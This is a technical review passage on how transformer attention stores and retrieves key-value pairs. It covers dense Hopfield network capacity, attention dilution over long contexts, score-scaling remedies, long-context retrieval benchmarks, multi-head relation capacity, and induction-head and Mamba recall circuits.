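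Mete Demircigil and colleagues replaced the powers with an exponential in 2017 and obtained a capacity of $2^{d/2}$, the square root of the number of possible network states, as *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes. That paper also describes the network's basins of attraction, the regions from which a damaged pattern returns to the stored one, as large. But at the full load of $2^{d/2}$, their radius shrinks to zero. In *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (2025), Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues studied this trade-off in a variant of the network. Larger basins reduced the number of patterns it could store, but that number still grew exponentially with *d*.

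### One attention step as an energy update

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential network to patterns and states with continuous entries. Apart from constants, their energy is

$$E(q)=-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,k_i\cdot q)+\frac12\,q\cdot q$$

The first term rewards a close match with any stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply the network prefers the best match. At a minimum the slope of the energy is zero, which gives an update rule:

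$$q_{\text{new}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i k_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(\beta\,k_i\cdot q)}{\sum_j\exp(\beta\,k_j\cdot q)}$$

With $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$, this update is one step of softmax attention in which every value equals its key. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the update leads to stationary points of the energy, which can be minima or saddle points.

How well a pattern survives the update depends on its separation from the others, which is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern:

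$$\Delta_i=k_i\cdot k_i-\max_{j\ne i}\,k_i\cdot k_j$$

If the query is exactly $k_i$, no other pattern can have more than $e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$ times the weight of $k_i$. There are *N* − 1 other patterns, and each is at most 2*M* away from $k_i$, where *M* is the length of the longest pattern. The error after one step is therefore at most

$$2M(N-1)\,e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$$

Ramsauer and colleagues proved a similar bound for queries that are only close to the pattern. One step is enough to retrieve a well-separated pattern, which matters because a transformer applies each layer only once.

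This bound treats every competing key as if it were as strong as the strongest one. For 1,000 random keys of 128 numbers and the usual $\beta$, it allows an error about as long as the key. For the same case, the ratio derived by Zhong and colleagues gives interference about a thousandth as long as the signal.

Softmax retrieval always leaves a small error because it gives every pattern some weight. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) replaced softmax with functions that set small weights to exactly zero. One of them, sparsemax, gives all the weight to the best match if its score is at least 1 higher than every other score. In the first worked example, the scaled scores were 1, 4 and 0, so sparsemax would return exactly (0, 1). The paper proved that the number of patterns can still grow exponentially with *d* when retrieval is exact.

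### Averages over many patterns

If a pattern is not well separated from the others, the update leads to an average of patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point, or state that the update leaves unchanged. The first lies near a single pattern, the second, which they call a metastable state, lies near the average of a group of similar patterns, and the third lies near the average of all patterns.

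To find out which of these occur in trained models, they examined the attention weights of BERT, a Google transformer that reads text in both directions. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens that made up 90 per cent of the weight. In many heads in the lower layers, the count was more than half of the tokens, which is close to a global average. In the middle layers, it was between an eighth and a half for many heads, and at most a thirty-second, or 16 tokens in a text of 512, for many others. For most heads in the last layers, it was between a thirty-second and an eighth.

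The counts measure how widely each head spreads its weight in a single step, not whether the heads would settle into the corresponding fixed points if the step were repeated. Still, they show that attention in BERT does more than look up one pair.

### Differences between a transformer and a Hopfield network

Santos and colleagues note that the update rule matches attention exactly only for a single head without learned projections. In a transformer, the values come from their own learned matrix and generally belong to a different space from the keys, so the head cannot use its output directly as its next query. Dehghani points out that an attention step with these values is still a softmax lookup but may not move towards a minimum of the energy.

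A transformer also applies a fixed stack of different layers once, instead of repeating one update until it converges. Between attention steps, it adds the outputs of several heads to the token's vector, normalises the vector and passes it through a feed-forward network. The Hopfield energy contains none of these operations.

The results for a single step still apply, because the attention weights depend only on the query and the keys. If one key scores far above all the others, the output is close to that key's value, whatever that value is. The convergence theorems do not apply directly.

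### What "exponential capacity" counts

An exponential capacity means that the number of keys a query can distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the keys. Each key-value pair still needs its own space in memory. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, every pair takes 256 numbers in the cache, so 900 million pairs would take 230 billion numbers for one head. Dehghani likewise points out that a Hopfield network that stores each pattern explicitly needs more parameters for every added pattern, and that an exponential number of stable states does not mean that a small matrix holds an exponential amount of data.

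The cache uses more numbers per pair than a single matrix does. At its best top-1 limit of 1,160 pairs, a 128 × 128 matrix uses 14 numbers per pair, although it also needs a list of values stored elsewhere.

The capacity that Ramsauer and colleagues proved is also small at the settings they give. For random patterns of equal length, the number that the network can store is, with probability 1 − *p*, at least

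$$N\ge\sqrt p\;c^{(d-1)/4}$$

where *c* depends on *d*, *p*, $\beta$ and the length of the patterns. Storing a pattern means here that every state within some sphere around it converges to a single fixed point, and that the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. With *d* = 20 and *p* = 0.001, they give *c* = 3.15, which guarantees about 7 patterns. With *d* = 75, they give *c* = 1.37, which guarantees about 11. The original Hopfield network would hold about 10 patterns at *d* = 75, if a few wrong entries are acceptable.

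Both settings use $\beta=1$, whereas attention uses $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$. With $d=128$, the usual attention scaling and patterns of length $\sqrt{127}$, the formula gives a capacity of less than one pattern for the same $p$. The theorem proves that capacity grows exponentially for a fixed $\beta$, but it is far too weak to predict how many patterns an attention head can store.

### The exact threshold and the effect of scaling

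Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, used statistical physics to calculate how many patterns the same continuous network can store before retrieval fails. For patterns with normally distributed entries and $\beta=1$, a typical pattern can be retrieved when the network stores up to $e^{d/2}$ patterns. Retrieving every pattern is harder because some are unusually short. Their lower bound on the number of patterns that can all be retrieved is $2^{d/4}$, even for very large $\beta$.

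The capacity for patterns of exactly equal length has no such limit and keeps rising with $\beta$, although the basins of attraction become very small. Results from simulations of small networks extrapolated reasonably well to the predicted thresholds.

Far below capacity, the basins of attraction are large. For a moderate number of patterns *N* and a fixed $\beta$, Lucibello and Mézard found that a random starting state needs a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$ with the right pattern to retrieve it. For 1,000 patterns with *d* = 128, this is about 0.33.

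Transformers divide the scores by $\sqrt d$, so the number of retrievable patterns grows as $e^{\sqrt d}$ instead of exponentially in *d*. At *d* = 128, this gives about 82,000 patterns, far fewer than the 900 million from the noise-to-signal ratio.

The two figures differ because they are based on different standards. Lucibello and Mézard require the right pattern to outweigh all the others combined, so that the output is close to the pattern in both direction and length. The ratio from Zhong and colleagues compares only the signal with the interference, and random wrong values largely cancel out. With 900 million random pairs, the right key would get only about 0.005 per cent of the weight, so the output would contain the stored value at only that fraction of its original length. The lower figure is the better guide if later layers need the value at close to full length.

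The following table compares the limits for random patterns or keys at *d* = 128. The formulas hold for large *d*, so the figures are approximate.

| Match between pattern and state | Standard | Limit | At *d* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | A few wrong entries | 0.138*d* | 18 |
| Square | A given pattern without errors | *d* / (2 ln *d*) | 13 |
| Third power | A given pattern without errors | *d*² / (6 ln *d*) | 560 |
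| Fourth power | A given pattern without errors | *d*³ / (30 ln *d*) | 14,400 |
| Exponential, binary patterns | Stored patterns are fixed points | 2^(*d*/2) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Softmax with scores divided by √*d* | Right pattern outweighs all others | e^√*d* | 82,000 |
| Softmax with scores divided by √*d* | Interference as long as the signal | e^(2√*d* − 2) | 9 × 10⁸ |

A trained head can differ from the last two rows because its learned matrices can make queries and keys longer, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$. The matrices can also spread keys more or less evenly than random keys.

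### Retrieval under noise

Petrova, Polyachenko and State (2026), in *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory*, studied whether retrieval at exponential loads survives random disturbances of the state, which physicists describe by a temperature. They found that the maximum load of $e^{0.5d}$ is reachable only at zero temperature. With $e^{\alpha d}$ random patterns in the memory, the best accidental match has an alignment of about $\sqrt{2\alpha}$, where 1 is a perfect match. At $\alpha=0.5$, some unrelated pattern therefore matches the state as well as the right one does. The calculation gives this ceiling because it treats the alignments as normally distributed even for extreme matches. Lucibello and Mézard did not find such a ceiling for patterns of exactly equal length.

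Petrova and colleagues found a critical temperature at every load for the exponential kernel. They compared this kernel with one that ignores all patterns below a similarity threshold. As long as no accidental match reaches the threshold, the wrong patterns contribute nothing, and in their theory retrieval works at any temperature.

Ota and Taki found a further weakness when the stored patterns have normally distributed entries. At every exponential load, a few unusually long patterns are more stable than the typical ones. A typical memory is therefore only metastable, and random disturbances could eventually move the network from it to one of the long patterns. Attention computes a single step without such disturbances, so neither result directly limits a transformer, but both suggest that the largest exponential capacities leave little margin for error.

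In *Attention over noisy examples*, Alemanno (2026) studied a single softmax step, with each entry of the output rounded to +1 or −1. The memory contained several noisy copies of each pattern but never the pattern itself, and the query was another noisy copy. If $\beta$ was too low, the other patterns outweighed the right one. If $\beta$ was too high, the step returned the single closest copy, including its errors. At intermediate values, the step averaged the copies of the right pattern and recovered the original about as well as a majority vote among them. Averaging similar keys can therefore give a better answer than retrieving any one of them.

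The range of $\beta$ in which this works widens with the square root of the pattern length. On real images of handwritten digits and clothing, accuracy was highest at values of $\beta$ above this range, where the theory for random patterns predicts that the step copies a single example. Alemanno also notes that a head with keys of about 64 numbers and a context of about 10,000 tokens lies between the limiting cases for which physicists usually derive formulas.

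## When attention fails to retrieve what it has stored

A key-value cache keeps every pair exactly, but attention can still fail to retrieve the right one. Softmax weights sum to one, so each new token takes some weight from the right token, and a query may match another key better than the right one. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that a longer context window does not by itself make a model's use of distant evidence reliable.

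### How far ahead the right key must be

Suppose the right key's score, after the division by √*d*ₖ, is higher than each of the other *N* − 1 scores by the same amount Δ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the right score gives the right key's weight:

$$a=\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

For a weight of 0.9, the lead Δ must be $\ln(9(N-1))$, which grows by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in the length of the text. If the lead stays the same as the text gets longer, the weight falls toward zero.

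| Keys in the cache | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 | Weight if the lead stays at 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.009 |

In real texts the wrong keys have different scores, and even a million irrelevant tokens do no harm if their scores are low enough. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if *m* wrong keys score within Δ of the right one, the right key's weight is at most $1/(1+me^{-\Delta})$. So if a constant fraction of the text stays within a fixed distance of the right score, that weight goes to zero as the text grows. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that ordinary training may not teach a model to widen the gap between the right score and the wrong ones when the relevant facts are rare among filler.

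### The ceiling on the lead

After training, the query and key matrices are fixed, and normalisation limits the length of the token vectors they act on. This limits the lengths of the queries and keys, and therefore the size of the scores. If queries and keys have 128 dimensions and lengths of at most √128, every score lies between −11.3 and 11.3, so no score can exceed another by more than 22.6.

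A lead of 22.6 would require every wrong key to point directly opposite the query. But if each key has to be retrievable by a query equal to itself, the average lead can be at most about 11.3, because many vectors cannot all point away from one another. A lead of 11.3 gives the right key a weight of 0.9 among 9,100 keys and one half among 82,000, the limit that the previous section gave for softmax with the usual scaling.

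In an early paper on this problem, *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a model with an attention head on sets of up to 16 items and found that the head's attention weights spread towards uniform on larger sets. If the highest and lowest scores among $N$ items differ by at most $\delta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/N$. In transformers with a finite vocabulary, the score difference in every layer has a bound that doesn't depend on $N$, so attention must disperse as $N$ grows.

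The theorem does not predict when this happens. For δ = 22.6, the bound only starts to limit the weights at about 6.7 billion tokens, and training can raise the bound by lengthening the query and key vectors.

### Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length

Since the required lead grows with ln *N*, one remedy is to multiply all scores by *s* ln *N*, where *s* is a constant or a learned number. This method is called Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax. The weight of the right key becomes roughly

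$$\frac{1}{1+N^{\,1-s\Delta}}$$

If *s*Δ is greater than 1, the weight now rises as the text grows. With *s* = 0.43 and an original lead of 3, the weight is 0.88 at a thousand keys and 0.98 at a million. With a lead of 2, *s*Δ is only 0.86, and the weight still falls from 0.28 to 0.13 over the same range. Scaling also cannot correct a wrong ranking. If a wrong key scores highest, a larger multiplier gives it even more weight.

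Too large a multiplier causes a different failure. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified layer in which the token vectors serve as queries, keys and values, and every two tokens have the same cosine similarity ρ. With a multiplier of γ ln *n* for *n* tokens, the layer's behaviour changes at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below this value, every token spreads its weight almost evenly, so the attention outputs are nearly identical. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so attention no longer moves information between tokens.

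Researchers disagree about how fast the multiplier should grow. SSMax and Alibaba's Qwen models use ln *n*, while YaRN, a method for extending context windows, in effect uses (ln *n*)². Analyses that treat the scores as normally distributed random numbers give the square root of ln *n*.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to how many keys score close to the top. They count the keys whose scores lie within *t* of the top score and find the smallest Λ for which this count never exceeds $e^{\Lambda t}$. The multiplier has to grow at the same rate as Λ. If every wrong key scores Δ below the top, Λ is ln *n*/Δ. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between the top score and most others widens as *n* grows, so the multiplier only needs to grow as √(ln *n*). *Scaling Limits of Long-Context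 Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that the keys closest to the query determine how fast the multiplier must grow.

Hayase and Karakida's experiments did not favour ln *n* either. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, the model predicted the text best with a multiplier that grew as ln *n* raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. They also trained a model with 124 million parameters to learn a separate multiplier for each position up to 1,024, and these multipliers grew roughly as ln *n* raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.5.

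### Ten thousand documents in one context

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution inside a trained transformer. They adapted the small open model Qwen3-0.6B to read a collection of documents and output the code identifying the one that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. Position numbers restarted with each document, so no position in the tests fell outside the training range.

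The table shows the results on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The second column gives the right document's share of the attention output in layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of its answer. The last column gives the results of a conventional retriever built from the same base model, which turns the question and each document into a single vector each and picks the document closest to the question.

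| Documents | Right document's share of the output | Correct answers, transformer | Correct answers, retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The attention output vector was only 36 per cent shorter for the largest collection than for the smallest. The layer still passed on a strong signal, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

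Dilution cannot explain the whole decline, because the retriever, which has no softmax over documents, also got much worse. The larger collections also contain more documents that closely resemble the right one. The two effects are easier to separate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, where the retriever fell only from 99.0 to 79.5 per cent while the transformer fell from 97.0 to 0.5.

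Two changes to the attention weights recovered much of this loss. With 10,000 HotpotQA documents, a version trained with SSMax answered 56.8 per cent of the questions correctly. The original model reached 78.5 per cent when its later layers could attend only to the 256 documents with the highest scores in layer 16. The layer 16 scores therefore still contained enough information to narrow the search.

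They were less reliable for choosing a single document. On MS MARCO, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98 per cent of questions when choosing among 500 documents, but for only 8 per cent when choosing among 10,000.

Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model from Google, without special training. Its accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent. They present this as the same collapse, but the final score is close to the retriever's 20.2 per cent, so the growing number of similar documents may explain most of the drop.

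### Nearly identical keys

Attention can mix the values of similar keys even in a short text. Suppose two keys have 128 numbers each, the typical length of √128 and a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the query equals the correct key, that key's attention score is only 0.11 higher than the other's. With only these two keys in the cache, their values get weights of 0.53 and 0.47.

A different query of the same length could separate the two keys better. The best one points along the difference between them and gives the right key a lead of 1.6, which produces weights of 0.83 and 0.17. But this query is almost at right angles to both keys, so its score with the right key is only 0.8 instead of 11.3, and that key would no longer stand out from the unrelated keys in a long text. To distinguish the right key easily from both the similar key and the unrelated ones, the model has to compute more distinct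 keys when it first reads the tokens.

### Distances beyond the training length

Many current transformers encode position by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key. The angle is proportional to the token's position, and each pair rotates at a different speed. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. When that distance is longer than any in training, the slowest pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

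A pair of entries that turns by 0.0001 radians per token has turned by 0.8 radians after 8,192 tokens and by 3.3 radians, more than half a circle, after 32,768. Entries that would match perfectly without rotation then lower the score, so even an exact match of content can score lower than a wrong key nearby. Methods such as YaRN slow the rotations so that the angles in a longer text stay within the range covered in training. Slower rotations do not remove dilution, so YaRN also adjusts the multiplier of the scores.

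### How many relations queries and keys can encode

Attention often has to find an item that is related, but not identical, to the current one, such as the capital of a country. The query and key matrices have to encode these relations, and they can hold only a limited number. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, considers *m* items with *m*′ links between them. For any selection of items that appears in the context, the layer must find the items linked to each one. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key dimension $D_K$, the number of heads times the length of a key.

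A lower limit follows from counting bits. If token vectors have $d_{\text{model}}$ entries, the query and key matrices together contain $2\,d_{\text{model}}D_K$ numbers. These numbers have to distinguish every possible set of *m*′ links among the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of items. With a fixed number of bits per number, this requires

$$D_K\;\ge\;c\,\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

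for some constant *c*. For example, specifying one distinct target for each of 6,144 items takes about 68,000 bits. With token vectors of 768 entries and one bit per number, $D_K$ must be at least 45. Adler also proved a bound of the same form for weights of unlimited precision, provided that their size is limited and the scores separate links from non-links by a fixed margin.

The bound applies to arbitrary relations the model learned in training, not to the number of pairs in the cache. A head that searches for an earlier copy of the current token needs far less room, because it can use the same matrix for queries and keys.

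Several small heads can encode more relations than one large head with the same total $D_K$. When there are more items than entries in a token vector, the token vectors overlap, so a head retrieving one item also picks up noise from others. In Adler's construction, this noise grows in proportion to the number of items the head handles. One head for all items needs a $D_K$ of order $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$. Splitting the items among $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads reduces the total to order $(m/d_{\text{model}})\log m$. Adler notes that the single-head figure holds only within this construction, so a better single-head design may exist.

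These figures assume that the layer takes the highest score from any head. With softmax, the other keys also dilute the weight on the correct key in each head. To offset this, the correct key's lead in score must grow with the logarithm of the context length. The lead in the construction grows as √*d*ₖ, so the key length per head, *d*ₖ, must grow as the square of that logarithm.

Adler trained small attention layers that used the highest score. The tests covered 64 to 512 items, with one target per item and contexts of 16 items. The smallest $D_K$ at which a layer reached an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 reflects both missed and false links) was close to $1.19\,m\log m/d_{\text{model}}$. The best layers used many heads with short keys, typically about 11 numbers long.

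A more realistic experiment used a full transformer layer with 6,144 token vectors from GPT-2. Given a token, the layer had to recall the partner it had learned for that token, find that partner among 16 pairs in the context and return the other member of the pair. With several heads, accuracy approached 100 per cent at a $D_K$ of 512. With one head and a $D_K$ of 256 or more, many training runs failed completely and the rest stalled at about 81 per cent. The failed runs suggest that a single head is also harder to train, which the capacity argument does not cover.

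Zhong and colleagues found that merging the heads in each layer of a 12-layer language model into a single head made softmax attention worse but improved linear attention.

### Whether memory stops changing in very long texts

Zhong and colleagues argue that an attention layer may gradually stop learning from its context as the text grows. They start from the matrix form of softmax attention, with transformed keys φ(*k*), and approximate the normalisation by dividing by the number of tokens *t*:

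$$S_t=\frac{t-1}{t}\,S_{t-1}+\frac1t\,v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

This memory is a running average in which the nth token has a weight of 1/n when it is added. Later tokens therefore change the memory less, and it settles towards a fixed value.

However, the factor (*t* − 1)/*t* also shrinks the old pairs, so every pair, old or new, counts for 1/*t*. A new pair can still determine the output if its exponential score is large enough to offset the 1/*t*. That again requires a lead of about ln *t*. For retrieval, the convergence argument therefore describes the same dilution, and it does not show that a layer ignores late information that matches strongly.

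The argument is more serious for a single-head recurrent layer that uses the delta rule. Such a layer adjusts its matrix until it maps each key to its value. Since the key $k=W_kx$ and the value $v=W_vx$ come from the same token vector *x*, the fixed matrix $W_vW_k^{-1}$ gives the right value for every possible token. Once the layer has reached this matrix, its output depends only on the current token.

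With several heads, the keys have fewer dimensions than the token vectors, so $W_k$ has no inverse. The best matrix then depends on the statistics of the text, so it can keep changing. Zhong and colleagues list other mitigating factors, including gates that let old content decay, short convolutions that mix neighbouring keys and values, and fluctuations that build up across layers.

### Questions that do not repeat the stored wording

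In the best-known test of long-context retrieval, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long irrelevant text. Recent models have largely saturated this test, according to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), but they still rely heavily on matching words and do worse when they have to find many needles.

The NoLiMa benchmark (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the matching words between the question and the needle, the sentence to be retrieved. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is a sentence placing Yuki's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, and some attention query has to use this connection to find the sentence.

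*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of two small open transformers on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER, another long-context benchmark.

| Model and test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
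| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Both models lose more than half of their NoLiMa accuracy between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only about a tenth on the other task. Dilution predicts this drop for a weak match, which starts with a small lead. The low scores at 4,000 tokens must have other causes, such as a failure to make the connection at all. The position encoding is part of the problem, because adjusting the rotations to the query raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7 to 56.5 per cent at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 per cent at 32,000.

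The content of the surrounding text matters as well as its length. In *UNREAL* (2026), passages retrieved for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the difference grew as the number of passages increased.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tested a model with full attention on texts of 16,000 tokens. The model found a single needle in 99 per cent of cases and the right one among several keys in 92 per cent, but followed a chain of variable assignments in only 17 per cent. Sharpening attention by scaling the queries with the logarithm of the text length raised these figures to 100, 98 and 19 per cent. This removed most of the errors with competing keys but hardly helped with the chain, where each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

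### Reading the same cache with better queries

A model can generate intermediate reasoning before it answers, which gives it more chances to search the cache. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this compensates for dilution. They put a one-line bug into a large code repository and showed Qwen3 models from 5 to 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. Accuracy fell sharply as the excerpt grew, although the bug stayed the same. Reasoning helped with short excerpts, but its benefit almost disappeared with long ones.

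A generated token receives the stored value only in proportion to the weight it gives to the right key. If every generated token gives that key a tiny weight, the additional text contains almost none of the value. The proof does not rule out that reasoning could help by rephrasing the question in words closer to the stored ones, which would produce a better query.

Bansal and colleagues then kept the cache fixed and adjusted only the query matrices, with a few training steps on random stretches of the same text. In theory, a step that rewards weight on the right key moves the query towards that key and away from the weighted average of all keys. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 30.8 to 43.6 per cent on questions about long dialogues in the LongBench-v2 benchmark, and from 40.0 to 46.0 per cent on questions about several documents.

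The training steps trained the models to predict the next token, not to retrieve information, so some of the gain may come from general adaptation to the text. But in the bug-finding and similar controlled tests, the adjusted models also kept more attention on the relevant tokens as the context grew. The keys and values had not changed, so the cache already contained information that the original queries had failed to retrieve.

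## How trained models write pairs and look them up

For associative recall, the key stored with a value has to describe the token before that value. But in a transformer's first layer, each key describes only its own token and position, so the model has to build new keys before it can search them. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads in different layers. Mamba can do it within one layer, because each layer starts with a short convolution that mixes every token with the few before it.

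### Two heads and one sentence

Suppose a text reads "Dr Varga was late so Dr" and each word is one token. The next word is probably "Varga". If attention in the first layer compared the last "Dr" with the earlier keys, it would match the first "Dr" and return "Dr", which is one position before "Varga".

A previous-token head in an early layer solves this problem. It matches on position, so each token attends to the one before it. The layer then adds an altered copy of the previous token to the current token's vector. The vector at "Varga" now encodes both "Varga" and "preceded by Dr".

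In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, computes its keys from the "preceded by" part of each vector and its values from the token itself. Its query comes from the current token, the last "Dr".

| Position | Token | Key describes | Matches the query "Dr" | Value contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr | start of text | no | Dr |
| 2 | Varga | Dr | yes | Varga |
| 3 | was | Varga | no | was |
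| 4 | late | was | no | late |
| 5 | so | late | no | so |
| 6 | Dr | so | no | Dr |

Softmax gives most of the weight to position 2, and the output raises the score of "Varga" as the next token.

If the text had also mentioned a Dr Okafor, two keys would match equally well and the head would mix the two names. Keys that describe several preceding tokens avoid this. Jelassi and colleagues use such keys to prove that transformers can copy long texts.

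### The circuit as three associative memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, described this circuit as three matrices, each a sum of outer products. They trained small transformers on character sequences with Shakespeare's letter-pair statistics, except that each sequence had a few trigger characters that were always followed by the same character. These successors varied between sequences, so the model could only learn them from the context. When a trigger appeared again, two-layer models predicted its successor with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, and one-layer models with about 55 per cent.

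In a simplified version of the model, the three matrices are

$$W_1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^{\top},\qquad W_2=\sum_k e_k\,{e'_k}^{\top},\qquad W_3=\sum_k u_k\,{e''_k}^{\top}$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector for position *t*, $e_k$ is the input vector of token *k*, and $u_k$ is the vector that scores token *k* as an output. The vectors $e'_k$ and $e''_k$ are the altered copies of token *k* that the first and second heads produce. $W_1$ gives a high score to the position just before the query. $W_2$ matches a token with the altered copy of the same token, and $W_3$ turns the retrieved copy into a score for the next token.

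Fixed random matrices produce the altered copies. A random matrix turns a vector with many dimensions into one almost at right angles to the original, so "Varga" and "preceded by Dr" can share one vector with little interference. The three weight matrices store only the general procedure, and the pair "Dr Varga" is in the key-value cache.

Bietti and colleagues also tracked the order in which the matrices learned their associations, and found that $W_3$ learned first. Before the heads have learned where to attend, attention is almost uniform and returns an average of all earlier tokens. The right answer is always part of this average, while other tokens appear in it only by chance, and this difference is enough to train $W_3$. Once $W_3$ works, attending to the right position improves the prediction, so $W_2$ and then $W_1$ can learn. The key matrices learned nothing while $W_3$ remained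 untrained. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps, one per matrix in this order, are enough to learn the circuit.

### When induction heads appear

Induction heads tend to form abruptly during the training of language models, as Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises their findings. Early in training, the models predicted tokens from how often each token appeared overall, and an earlier occurrence of the same phrase did not improve their predictions. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using their context.

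Removing a head from a trained model shows only that this model needs the head, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened in how the heads form. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* that even a one-layer transformer could learn induction with an added convolution of length two, which replaces the previous-token head by mixing each token with the one before it.

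The timing depends on how the training text is divided up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, gave models a random sequence twice in a row. They measured how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the token after its first occurrence. For batches of *B* texts with *C* tokens each, this attention starts to rise after about

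$$e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. With texts of 1,024 tokens, that is 46 million tokens for batches of 16 texts and about 410 million for batches of 512. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

For the Pythia models, which used batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 820 million tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports induction in Pythia 1B only at about 6 billion tokens. But the paper looked at just ten checkpoints, and the formula estimates when the rise begins, so the two figures may describe the same process. The paper also found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. Most of the final ones appear within roughly the first 1 per cent of training, but some heads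 that dominate early lose the pattern later.

Induction heads need repetition in the training text. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, none formed when texts had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30 per cent of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens. But their abrupt formation does not seem to require particular examples at that moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the most influential examples were spread evenly over training, and induction heads still formed when the experimenters masked 95 per cent of the examples in the 100 steps around the transition.

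One possible explanation is that the circuit's parts do little for the prediction until they work together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) described the training of a small transformer using 19 numbers. Three of them make up the induction head, and the loss fell as these three grew. Training only these three produced almost the same loss curve, though the loss fell slightly faster.

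### The circuit in Mamba

Koren and colleagues looked for the corresponding circuit in Mamba models trained on MQAR. They proposed one for a simplified single-layer Mamba, with no gate, nonlinear functions, normalisation or decay of old content. What remains is linear attention with a short convolution in front of it. In the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the circuit handles the pair B 3 as follows:

1. The layer makes two copies of every token's vector, and the convolution delays one copy by one position. At the 3, the layer therefore has the vectors for B and 3 side by side.
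2. A projection compresses the delayed vector, B, into a shorter one, which becomes the key.
3. The state adds the outer product of the combined vector (B, 3) and this key.
4. When the final B arrives, a second projection compresses it in the same way to form the query. Multiplying the state by this query returns approximately the vector (B, 3), plus interference from other pairs.
5. The output projection keeps the half that contains 3 and compares it with the vector of every token in the vocabulary.

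Koren and colleagues call the compression a linear hash. A hash function turns an item into a short code that a program uses to find the item's place in a table. Here the code is a list of numbers computed by a fixed matrix. The same token always gets the same code, and the codes of different tokens overlap only slightly. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result on random projections, the code length only has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also used this circuit to derive a scaling law for recall in Mamba.

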